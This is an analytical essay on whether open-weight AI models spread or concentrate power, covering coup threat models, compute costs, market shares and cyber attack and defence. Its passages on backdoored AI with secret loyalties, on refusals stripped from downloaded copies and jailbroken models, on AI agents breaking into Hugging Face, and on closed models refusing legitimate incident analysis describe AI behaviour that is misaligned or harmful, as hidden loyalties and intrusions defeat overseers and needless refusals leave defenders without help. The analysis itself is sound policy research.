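Customers of a hosted model see only its answers. Someone who holds the weights can also trace what happens inside the model between question and answer, alter parts of it to see what changes, and repeat a test years later on exactly the same file. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, thinks more people would find flaws this way. Howard quotes researchers at Stanford and Princeton who worried that weaknesses in closed models might go unnoticed until they had caused harm. (The July letter's signatories go further and claim that openness makes AI safer overall, which depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more.)

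Inspecting open models is a limited check on power. Researchers who examine an open model learn about that model and possibly others like it, but much less about the models OpenAI or the Pentagon runs in private. They also usually lack the open model's training data, so they may be able to see that it favors one political party over another without being able to tell whether anyone intended it.

Inspection is more useful when an institution uses a published model on the public. If a tax office used an open model to choose whom to audit, taxpayers' lawyers could in principle run the same model and look for bias. They would need to know which model the office used, what instructions it gave the model and whether it had fine-tuned it. Publishing the original weights doesn't guarantee access to this information, so the lawyers would need a law that requires the office to disclose it.

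### Dissidents

*Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, by Alex Gladstein in Journal of Democracy, makes the most direct case about political power. His organization, the Human Rights Foundation, trains activists to use AI. He asks readers to imagine a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand planning a protest for the next day. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions, a government can ask the company for them, and a spy or a dishonest employee can steal them. If she runs a model on her own laptop, her questions never leave it. Hosted services also usually require a credit card from a bank that the company trusts, which excludes billions of people. The activists he has worked with have built apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet is down.

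Besides giving consumers more choice, this gives people who oppose a government a tool that the government would like to take away or watch. The weakness of weight-level limits also has a benefit here, because a limit that nobody could remove would restrict dissidents as well as criminals. If a Chinese developer trained its model to avoid questions about the Communist Party, activists could remove that limit as easily as somebody else could remove a refusal to help with weapons.

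Gladstein overstates some of this. He writes that nobody can stop a person downloading a model from Hugging Face, but governments often block websites. By his own account, Nvidia has acquired Hugging Face, so the leading seller of AI chips now owns the main distributor of open models, though people can still share copies on a drive. He also concedes that models small enough for a phone aren't powerful enough to run the assistants activists need, so access to those assistants depends largely on what hardware people can get. The secret police can also download the same model and run far more copies of it. Gladstein answers that one can't fight a dictator who has AI without AI. He is probably right, but having AI would give dissidents a way to resist without necessarily giving them an advantage.

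### Three ways to take over a country

A cheaper supplier or a private assistant makes people less dependent, but it doesn't restrain a president or a chief executive. Davidson and colleagues describe the worst case a check would have to prevent, in which a small group might use AI that outperforms the best human experts at things like hacking, strategy and weapons design to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. They find three routes to such a takeover.

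One route to concentrated power is AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leaders. Even dictators need soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. Replacing them with robots and AI systems that obey one person would remove that constraint. A second route is AI with secret loyalties, which appears to serve the government or the public while working for somebody else. A chief executive could order the company's AI researchers (by then also AIs) to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of AI, which would pass it on to later generations. An army could eventually buy one of these systems. The third route is exclusive access, where a few people have AI so much better than everyone else's that they can out-plan, out-hack and out-argue any opposition. One route can make another easier. For instance, someone with exclusive access can hide a loyalty that no outsider has the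 tools to find.

**Exclusive access.** Open weights help most with this problem because they address it directly. Davidson and colleagues write that if everyone had the same AI capabilities, a small group would still struggle to take over, since others could keep it in check. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of an elected leader who gradually takes over the courts and the legislature, as happened in Venezuela, with both sides manoeuvring for years. A leader who has powerful AI and can deny it to the opposition gains a large advantage. With a good open model, opposition lawyers, legislators and journalists could work out the leader's next move and prepare for it, and nobody could cut off their access to the model.

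How good the model is matters a great deal. Open models now trail by some months, and a lag of months can become a very large difference if progress speeds up. If progress runs at $s$ times its present rate, a lag of $L$ months is worth

$$G = sL$$

months of progress at today's rate. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone brings three years' worth of progress. That would make $s$ equal to 9. A six-month lag would then be worth four and a half years, and the opposition's model would be further behind than GPT-2 was behind ChatGPT. The lag might shrink if followers speeded up too. But the leaders would also have more reason than ever to keep their best models to themselves, so open weights offer the strongest protection before such an acceleration and the least during it.

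Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing strategic abilities widely, giving hacking abilities first to people who defend important systems, and restricting military ones to several government bodies. An open release can't easily follow that plan, because the released file contains all of the model's abilities.

Open weights offer some protection against secret loyalties, because outsiders can search a published model for hidden aims and should get better at it with practice. A government can choose a model that several independent groups have examined, run its own copy and check that nobody has changed it. But the model most likely to be secretly loyal to a chief executive is one the company never publishes. Davidson and colleagues add that finding a well-hidden loyalty may require either the training data, which open-weight developers rarely release, or AI as good as the AI that hid it.

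Openness can also spread hidden loyalties. If many countries and companies build on the same few base models, a loyalty hidden in one of them could survive fine-tuning and appear in every product derived from it. Buying from several suppliers offers limited protection. Davidson thinks plotters could succeed with the secret loyalty of only 10% of an automated army if the other 90% did nothing during a confused constitutional crisis. An army that bought equally from five suppliers would exceed that share if one of them were compromised. Stopping the plotters would then require the other systems to resist, and whether they did would depend on their instructions, not on whether anyone can download them.

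**Open loyalty to leaders.** Open weights change very little here, because the loyalty isn't hidden and the leader's advantage lies in commanding the robots, which a citizen with an excellent model on a laptop still doesn't have. Davidson says on the 80,000 Hours podcast that industrial countries did well by having educated, free populations, and that AI may remove that reason for treating people well. A downloaded model makes its owner more capable, but it doesn't make the state need that person's work again.

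Open release could even make this route easier. A company that hosts its model can refuse certain government uses, and Davidson and colleagues count technically enforced terms of service among the few protections that a leader can't remove alone. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon suggests how such a refusal might go. In March 2026, after tense talks about the use of Anthropic's AI in warfare, the Pentagon labelled the company an unacceptable supply chain risk. With an open model, a government could download it and retrain it to obey without needing a supplier's consent.

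Some people would welcome the loss of the company's veto. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, complains that companies controlling access to the best models come to see themselves as governors of the technology, and that good intentions "are not a governance system". That is a fair objection to leaving the decision with a company. But taking away the company's veto doesn't give it to the courts or the voters, so unless someone else can object, the government just faces one fewer obstacle.

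### Would open weights arm the plotters?

Open release equips the opposition, but it also equips anyone who wants to seize power or cause chaos. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. They also expect very capable hacking AI to be able to disable or take over automated military systems. If an open model could do this, plotters wouldn't need a senior job at an AI company or anyone's permission. They might need only a few people and some rented servers. In a footnote, Davidson and colleagues add that someone could release the weights of an AI that seizes power by itself and then hands the power back, though they don't claim this is likely.

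Defenders of openness can reply that disrupting a country is much easier than ruling it. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that most soldiers in a coup want to be on the winning side and so back whoever they expect to win. This is why plotters rush to the radio station to announce that they have already won. A group whose AI is no better than everybody else's has little to make its victory look inevitable, and the government it attacks will have the same model and many more computers to run it on. Howard argues more generally that most people aren't "Bad Guys" and will use AI to create and protect. Neither point helps much if hacking favours the attacker, or if the plotters are content with disruption.

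The reply works best against outsiders. A colonel who already commands troops doesn't need AI to supply an army, but does need help with planning, propaganda and judging which other officers would join in. An open model could provide all of this in private. Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to refuse to help with coups and to alert independent people when someone asks for such help. But the colonel can remove the refusal from a downloaded copy, and nobody receives the alert.

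A president or the head of an AI company could probably get an unrestricted closed model anyway, so open release would mostly equip their opponents better, while giving the colonel a new source of help. Which effect matters more depends on the country. Established democracies have very few military coups, and Davidson thinks the more realistic danger there is elected leaders dismantling the checks on their power. Denying those leaders a monopoly on good AI is probably worth the added risk from the colonel. It may well not be worth that risk in a country where officers have taken power twice in the last decade.

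## How much power does a downloaded model confer?

A free model helps a hospital, an opposition party or a colonel only if they can run it. Small models run on ordinary laptops, but the open models closest to the frontier need hardware that few people own, so most of their users rent access from a company that has it. A release's effect on the balance of power therefore depends on what else people need to run the model and who controls those resources.

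### Running Kimi K3

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Like its successor K3.1 Pro, the model has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits (half a byte) each. The chips that run large models, called accelerators, often have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so the number needed is

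$$\frac{2.8\times10^{12}\times 0.5\ \text{bytes}}{80\times10^{9}\ \text{bytes}} = 17.5$$

which means at least 18 chips for the weights alone.

The real figure is slightly higher. The model's description page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives the format as MXFP4, which uses 4 bits per weight plus a shared 8-bit scale for every block of 32 weights. That comes to 4.25 bits per weight, or 1.49 terabytes. Featherless AI's *How to run Kimi K3 locally* puts the published files at about 1.56 terabytes, probably because some parts of the model use a more precise format. This raises the minimum to 20 chips, not counting the memory needed for the text the model is working on. Northflank, a hosting company, notes that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for serving customers and hasn't published a minimum. Newer chips have more memory, and one very expensive server with eight of Nvidia's B300s can hold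 the whole model.

Renting 20 chips at an assumed $4 an hour each costs $80 an hour, or about $700,000 for a year of continuous use. The recommended 64 would cost about $2.2 million a year. A university or a mid-sized company could pay that with good reason. A small newspaper could rent the chips for an afternoon but couldn't afford to run the model continuously.

Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights, under 4% of the total, for each fragment of text it processes. Most of its layers contain 896 groups of weights, called experts, and each fragment passes through 16 of them. This greatly reduces the arithmetic and therefore the cost of running the model. It saves little memory, because the next fragment may need different experts, so all of them have to stay loaded.

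By contrast, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 4 gigabytes at 4 bits each and fits comfortably on an ordinary laptop. It can translate, summarise or answer questions about a document without an internet connection. But it is 350 times smaller than Kimi K3 and a poor substitute for it in long programming or research tasks.

Most downloads are of even smaller models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. In 2025 the mean downloaded model had 20.8 billion weights, but the median had only 406 million. They attribute the difference to growing inequality between a few users with a lot of computing power and everyone else. That is probably part of the explanation, but many small models also do narrow jobs that don't require a bigger model, such as sorting text or matching pictures to captions.

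### Copies and hours

Two people with the same weights can have very different amounts of power, because one may be able to run thousands of copies for months while the other can run one for an evening. Suppose a job needs $W$ hours of work from a single AI agent and divides neatly into parts. With $n$ installed copies of the model, each running $k$ agents at once, it takes

$$T = \frac{W}{nk}$$

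A city government might need 10,000 agent-hours to search all its software for security flaws. (All the figures in this example are invented, apart from the 20 chips.) If the city rents one 20-chip installation that runs 50 agents, the search takes 200 hours, a little over eight days, and costs $16,000. A company with 100,000 chips could run 5,000 installations and finish the same search in under three minutes. Its chip time would also cost $16,000, since it would use 5,000 times as many chips for one five-thousandth of the time.

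So for a single job with no deadline, the city isn't badly off. It is much worse off if attackers with more chips are searching the same software. It is also worse off when the work never ends, because the company can do 5,000 such searches in the time the city takes to do one. Mass surveillance, propaganda and automated research are all never-ending work.

Computing power also affects how good each answer is. Kimi K3 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the user can set the effort to low, high or max. Moonshot used max for all its published scores. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers requests that business software sends to AI developers through the company's gateway. It reports that Kimi K3 uses about twelve times as many tokens (fragments of text) per request as the earlier K2.5, because people use it for long tasks. Someone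 who can't afford that many tokens has the same weights but gets less out of them than the published scores suggest.

A developer has its model's weights before anyone else, but may still be unable to run enough copies. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity.

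### Customers and insiders

Open models trail the best public models by some months, and the laboratories' internal models by longer. If an open model is six months behind the public frontier, and a laboratory finishes its models three months before releasing them, someone with the open weights is nine months behind the laboratory's staff. Laboratories never release some of their models, so outsiders can't measure the full gap.

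Compared with the laboratories' customers, people with open weights may be better placed than the lag suggests, because a paying customer doesn't always get the full ability of a closed model. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, tested several models on 80 of its own programming tasks, some related to security. Claude Fable 5 handed 13 tasks to a fallback and refused one, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten. Fable 5 still got the highest score, 76.9, against 72.9 for Kimi K3 and 64.8 for Sol. The exact scores deserve some caution because Moonshot competes with the makers of the closed models.

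Open release therefore narrows the gap between what the public and the laboratories' customers can do, and it may even put the public ahead in work that safeguards tend to block. The laboratories' own staff keep their advantage, which is the one that matters most to anyone worried about a small group seizing power.

### A supply that could stop

People who download a model soon want a better one. In July 2026, 81% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway went to models that it hadn't offered six months earlier. If developers stopped publishing weights, many people would probably be looking to replace their model within a year.

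Very few companies can supply an open-weight model. Alibaba, whose Qwen models have the most downloads on Hugging Face, began keeping its best models closed in September 2025. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) describes how the company released three closed models within three days the following spring and promised open ones only in "developer-friendly sizes". ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes the change to a shortage of money. By its count, Gulf investors had put about $100 million into the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. The Chinese government praised open source but provided little funding for it.

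So far, the retreat hasn't become general. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June, Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July, and Alibaba said it would soon release the weights of a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen model. Meta, which had also turned to closed models in April, published new open weights in August. Predictions that open release is about to end have often been wrong, but these reversals show how quickly a company can change its policy.

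The Chinese government could change its policy too. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech called for security and control as well as open source and sharing, and that Chinese rules on generative AI give the two aims equal weight. Many people took the speech as a settled commitment to open source, but Webster thinks Beijing hasn't decided how to balance the two. Homeland Security News Wire reports that the planning ministry has tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and that the standards body has begun drafting rules for how developers release open models.

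### Hosts and chips

People who can't run a large open model themselves can rent it from a host, and hosting is fairly competitive. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5.

Renting lacks some of the advantages of a download, though, because the host can see the customer's requests and close the account. A government with authority over all the hosts can cut a customer off from all of them.

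Chips are a tighter constraint. Featherless AI's guide to running Kimi K3 covers accelerators from Nvidia and AMD, both American companies. The United States has restricted China's access to the most powerful chips since October 2022. The US government can't withdraw Kimi K3's weights, but it can make the hardware that runs them harder to buy in other countries. Chips that people already own will keep working, so a country that wants independence has to buy its chips before a dispute starts.

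### Does talk of openness help large companies?

Widder, Whittaker and West argue in *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024) that openness alone doesn't disturb the concentration of power in AI. The paper develops the argument of their 2023 paper, *Open for Business*. It divides AI into models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power. Publishing a model lets other people inspect it, reuse it and build on it, but doesn't give them the data, the workers who labelled the data, or the chips, and a few large companies have most of those.

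They also argue that large companies gain from talking about openness. When outsiders build on a company's free model or software, the company can absorb their improvements and hire people who already know its tools. Meta has benefited this way from PyTorch, free software that most AI researchers use. Calling their products "open" can also help companies win favourable laws, because politicians associate the word with volunteers and small firms. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts some open-source systems from part of its rules.

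Some of this is truer now than when they wrote it. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with publicly available training data fell from about 79% in 2022 to about 39% in 2025.

Other changes favour openness. In 2024 the best-known open models came from Meta, one of the world's largest companies. The strongest now come mostly from much smaller Chinese firms. Between April and July 2026, Google's share of the tokens on Vercel's gateway fell from nearly 40% to 11%, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to about a quarter. The four largest closed developers' share of spending also fell below 93% for the first time in seven months, but it was still 89%. Widder and colleagues were right that publishing weights doesn't redistribute chips or data, but it has allowed newcomers to take customers from established companies.

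### A third of the usage for 4% of the revenue?

Mozilla announced in July 2026 that open models do roughly a third of real-world AI work but receive only 4% of the revenue. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, attributes the findings to a survey of 1,494 developers and a large set of OpenRouter data, though Mozilla's own announcement mentions a survey of more than 950. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Mozilla's State of Open Source AI report* (2026), the "third" is a share of the tokens on OpenRouter. It therefore excludes people who use ChatGPT directly or run a model on their own computer. Nagle and Yue put OpenRouter at just under 1% of the market.

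The two halves of Mozilla's claim also seem to come from different periods. Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter from May to September 2025 and found that open models had 4.18% of the revenue, but with 20.67% of the tokens. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* likewise gives 20% and 4% when it describes Mozilla's data. Prices offer a way to check. If open models have a share $v$ of the tokens and $s$ of the spending, their average price relative to closed models is

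$$p = \frac{s/v}{(1-s)/(1-v)}$$

Nagle and Yue's two shares imply that open models are about one-sixth as expensive as closed ones, which agrees with the prices they measured. Mozilla's shares imply that open models are one-twelfth as expensive.

| Source | Period | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending | Implied price relative to closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | May–September 2025 | 21% | 4% | 1/6 |
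| Mozilla | Published July 2026 | About 33% | 4% | 1/12 |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% | Under 1/10 |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% | 1/6 |

Even so, Mozilla's claim was close to what Vercel saw in June, according to its report *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). The claim was out of date almost immediately, because open models' share of spending more than doubled in July. Nearly all of that increase came from Moonshot and Z.ai. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that open models reached a record 62% of tokens on Vercel's gateway on 22 August.

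Vercel's data is also limited. It covers only four open-weight developers, all Chinese, and values every request at the list price. Vercel's customers build software and can change models by editing one line of code, so they probably switch more readily than most businesses do. Open models look much less important in a broader set of companies. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp on firms that pay for AI. Only 6.1% of them paid for a platform that serves open models in July, up from 4.5% in January.

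Tokens are also a rough measure of work. A model that reasons at length uses more tokens to reach the same answer, and a thousand tokens of casual chat count as much as a thousand tokens of legal analysis.

Open models can have a large effect even with a small share of revenue, since low prices are much of their appeal. Nagle and Yue simulated customers switching from closed models to open ones that cost less and scored higher. Average prices would fall by over 70%, and customers across the whole market would save an estimated $24.8 billion in a year. The estimate considers only price and test scores, but customers may have had good reasons to pay more, such as better support or distrust of foreign models.

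It is harder to tell whether open models force closed ones to become cheaper. Mozilla says the price of GPT-4-level ability fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years, and attributes most of the drop to open weights. But chips and software also improved over that period, and closed developers were competing with one another. On Vercel's gateway, the average price per token fell 13.6% in July 2026, almost entirely because customers moved to cheaper models. Anthropic received 65% of the spending for 30% of the tokens, and its prices rose from 3.4 to 4.4 times everyone else's average, partly because Fable 5 had returned. So far, cheap open models have given customers an alternative but have not forced the most expensive developer to charge less.

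### Who supplies the downloads

Downloads capture some of the private use that OpenRouter and Vercel miss. Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day. For their main figures they included only models less than a year old, because old software keeps fetching old models that nobody really uses. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads. Their share then fell sharply as volunteers and individuals began to publish altered versions of image models. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads, American developers 15.8% and unaffiliated individuals 33.8%.

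These figures reflect who posts models more than who trains them, so the market may be less open than they suggest. The largest source that year, with 16.4%, was a community that converts other people's models into formats that run well on home computers. DeepSeek and Qwen together had about 14% under their own names, and many of the converted copies also started as theirs. A Stanford analysis described in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* found that 63% of new fine-tuned models in September 2025 used a Chinese base model.

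Longpre and colleagues measured concentration by summing the squares of the developers' shares of downloads. The result is 1 if one developer has every download and 0.1 if ten developers have equal shares. It fell for several years, then began to rise again in 2025 as more people settled on the same few Chinese models. Many people can adapt a model, but they depend on a handful of companies to train good ones.

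### Why companies give models away

Moonshot had a good reason to publish Kimi K3 because it had too few chips to serve all the customers who wanted the model. It therefore lost less by letting other companies serve them, and those companies' hardware spread the model much further than its own could. Alibaba published Qwen models to sell computing. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has argued that developers who use small Qwen models on their own machines will also need Alibaba's cloud for heavier work.

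Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models, and Hugging Face (2026) ranks it as the strongest contributor of new material among the big technology companies. According to Carey, the Chinese government's AI-Plus directive promotes open release to spread Chinese models and reduce dependence on American ones. Homeland Security News Wire notes that the models can be distributed abroad without an export licence.

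Companies that keep their weights closed also have money at stake. Krywko quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who wrote that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism". OpenAI would lose a great deal of business in such a world.

These motives don't show that either side is wrong, but they help predict how long companies will keep releasing open-weight models. Alibaba gave away its best models until it had built an audience, then began charging for them. Moonshot may do the same if it gets enough chips to serve its own customers. Nvidia's interest seems likely to last longer because every copy of a model needs chips to run, though Nvidia has little reason to support models that run well on competitors' chips.

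### Which kinds of power spread

Open weights spread the power to use AI most widely. Anyone with a laptop can use a small model in private, and anyone with some money can rent a large one by the hour. The limits are mostly practical. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models, but only 51% had put one into a finished product or service, compared with 63% for closed models. Developers who had given up on open models mainly blamed the difficulty of connecting and maintaining them. Companies with good engineers therefore gain the most. The payments company Stripe cut its costs of running AI by 73% when it switched to open models.

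The power to adapt a model spreads too, though less evenly. Full fine-tuning usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the software also has to track how each weight has been changing. For Kimi K3 that is about 45 terabytes, or 560 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A method called LoRA takes much less memory because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones.

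Downloaded models also make users less dependent on any one supplier, provided that they have a second model ready and somewhere to run it. Vercel's figures for Fable 5 show how readily customers switch. The American government let Anthropic restore the model on 1 July, after nearly three weeks, and its daily volume soon returned to the earlier level. But nine in ten of the teams that used it that month had never used it before, which suggests that many of the original customers had settled on another model. Many may have chosen another closed model, though, and Vercel's gateway makes switching unusually easy.

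Publishing a model's weights doesn't change who can train a leading model, though it gives smaller developers a better starting point. Data centre owners still control the capacity to run AI on a very large scale, and the laboratories with the most capable models haven't released them.

Different uses of power need different amounts of computing. A lawyer challenging a government decision may need one good model for a few hours, which open weights can provide. A government that wants to read every citizen's messages needs an enormous number of copies running all the time, and downloading the weights doesn't provide the chips to run that many.

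## Does wide access help attackers or defenders more?

Criminals can rent enough chips to run a good open model for an afternoon, and so can the people who protect hospitals and companies from them. Whether everyone else ends up safer depends on which group gains more from the model. There is now a fair amount of evidence about hacking. There is less evidence about biology, but the arguments are clearer.

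### The letter and Amodei's reply

The companies that signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights, which Microsoft hosts, admit that a developer can't control released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. They still expect open release to improve security. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They also expect that when many people can examine a model, somebody will find and fix its weaknesses, as has happened with open-source software. Closed models can fail too, sometimes in ways that outsiders can't see, and if a society relies on a few of them, each is a single point of failure. Some of the signatories, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell computer security.

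Dario Amodei replied in a statement that Anthropic published a few days later. He agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. But he rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and wanted to settle the matter with tests before release.

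Amodei has the stronger argument on safeguards, because the comparison with open-source software fails when the attacker is the one running the model. When someone finds a flaw in a web server, the maintainers repair it, and the people who install the repair protect themselves. A model's refusal to help with a weapon protects other people, who can't install anything on the attacker's copy. Research on open models can still improve the safeguards of the next model. The comparison also works better for weaknesses that endanger the model's own user, such as a tendency to obey instructions hidden in a web page, because that user has a strong reason to install a fix.

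Even in ordinary software, open code is only safe if somebody competent reads it. Very few people read the code that contained Heartbleed, a flaw in the open-source encryption library OpenSSL. The flaw left passwords exposed on a large share of the web's secure servers for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014.

The claim that defenders need comparable models is harder to dismiss, and an incident that same month gave its supporters their best example.

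### The Hugging Face break-in

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team didn't yet know who the intruder was. The team had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and needed to assess the damage quickly. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team gave the log to AI agents, which reconstructed the sequence of events, listed the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days.

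The team first tried closed models through commercial APIs. Analysing an attack means submitting the attacker's commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then finished the analysis with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company. Hugging Face didn't name the closed models at first. Fortune (2026) found in the company's later, fuller account that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused a large part of the work.

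The case shows that a provider's safeguards can block a legitimate defender during an emergency, and that the defender can use a model on its own machines instead. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and check such a model before they need one.

The incident is much weaker evidence that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, because only the defender used an open model. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, adds that OpenAI later identified an internal research model running with reduced safeguards as mainly responsible. If nobody had published a model's weights, the break-in could have happened in much the same way, and Hugging Face would have taken longer to understand it.

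A single case also can't show how often safeguards block defenders, or how soon a provider would lift the block on request. Commey points out that it would take matched trials to estimate these things and how much difference GLM-5.2 made. Hugging Face is an unusual victim because it employs AI engineers, has spare servers and depends on open models for its business, although it said its experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. In the comments below the disclosure, one reader asked whether smaller organisations without such hardware would be helpless. Another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four of Nvidia's small Spark computers, which a modest company could afford.

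Other defenders have had similar trouble. SC Media quotes a security specialist who still uses the older Claude Opus 4.6 because the safeguards on newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports a stronger claim by David Sacks, the former White House adviser, that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to handle. He wrote this on 19 July, eight days before Moonshot published K3's weights, so whoever fixed the bugs was presumably using Moonshot's hosted service. If so, the help came from a provider with looser safeguards, and an American provider could offer the same help to vetted defenders without publishing its weights.

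### What attackers do with open models

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast in May 2025 that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws. In late September 2026, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the summer's record number of software fixes.

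Two months later the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its officials, quoted by Johnson (2026) in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, attributed the rise to attackers combining "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" with automated frameworks that security testers had built to probe their clients' defences. Organisations in several sectors reported incidents ranging from outages to intruders taking over systems.

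The models can be very cheap indeed. Commey cites AISI's estimates for one long simulated attack on a network, at the developers' list prices. It would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could therefore make about 70 with V4-Pro, and might not mind if each were less likely to succeed. (These prices exclude the attacker's own time.)

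Eric Loui of CrowdStrike told a conference in November that even older open models such as DeepSeek's can be powerful hacking tools with the right software around them. He said their safeguards are easy to overcome, and at worst the attacker has to start a new session and try again. Many attackers therefore don't need to alter the weights. CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Loui described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions, and the agent found a way in within 90 minutes.

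The NCSC's finding also covers closed models, which attackers can access without authorisation through resellers. The officials didn't say how many attacks relied on each kind. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets also sell "jailbroken" models, whose safeguards someone has already bypassed. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, reviewed a year of Anthropic's reports on the misuse of its own closed models and found that AI had let unskilled attackers work at the technical level of far more capable ones. The firm adds that Anthropic can't see attackers who choose open models to avoid being watched, so the data probably understates what the most capable attackers do.

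Without open models, some attackers would go to the resellers, where they would probably pay more and would risk losing access whenever a provider noticed them. Open weights make attacks cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC doesn't think they have made new kinds of attack possible. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes it as saying that the tools provide no capability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack, and that good ordinary security would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

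This should reassure people who fear open models, but it also weakens the letter's case. Most of the victims lacked people to install existing fixes and find forgotten machines, not a model as good as the attacker's. A free model doesn't help much with that unless it can do the work itself.

### Why attack is easier to automate

David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, doesn't think AI can do that work reliably yet. According to Martin's September article, he sees attack as mostly a technical problem with a clear measure of success, which is whether the program gets in. AI agents do well when they can check their results this easily. Defenders have no such signal, because a quiet month may mean either that the defences are good or that nobody has noticed the intruder.

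Mistakes also hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker loses almost nothing when an attack fails, but a defender works on systems that people are using, so a faulty repair can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Someone therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, and a better model doesn't reduce the time this takes.

Equal access to a model can help attackers more than defenders. In a hypothetical case, an attacker needs 10 days of analysis to find a way into a company. The company needs 2 days of analysis to find the same flaw and 20 days to test a repair and get it approved. If both sides get a model that makes analysis ten times as fast, the attacker's time falls from 10 days to 1, while the defender's falls only from 22 days to 20.2, because testing and approval still take 20 days.

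Defenders also have advantages. The automated frameworks generate a lot of activity and are easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that future ones may be stealthier. AISI and the NCSC have described how defenders can use AI to strengthen systems, detect and investigate intrusions, and automate parts of the response. Hugging Face first noticed its intruder with the help of an AI system that separates real warnings from daily noise.

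Repairs also last, because no model can exploit a flaw once every owner of the program has fixed it. Years of cheap attacks could therefore leave the remaining systems considerably safer. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, compares the process to a forest fire that does widespread damage but clears away the brush. Organisations that can afford to fix their flaws before they are attacked will fare better than a small hospital running old equipment.

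### Why biology may be worse

Amodei gives biology as an example of an imbalance. He worries that sufficiently capable models may help someone quickly make weapons from potential pandemic viruses, using widely available materials. He thinks defence would take years even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the rollout of COVID-19 vaccines.

The timetable of those vaccines suggests that a comparable model would help defenders little. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine in January 2020, two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and American regulators authorised it that December. Testing and manufacturing took nearly all of the eleven months in between, and much of the world waited far longer for doses. A model that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days. It might also have helped to plan the trials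 and run the factories, but researchers would still have had to wait to see whether vaccinated volunteers fell ill.

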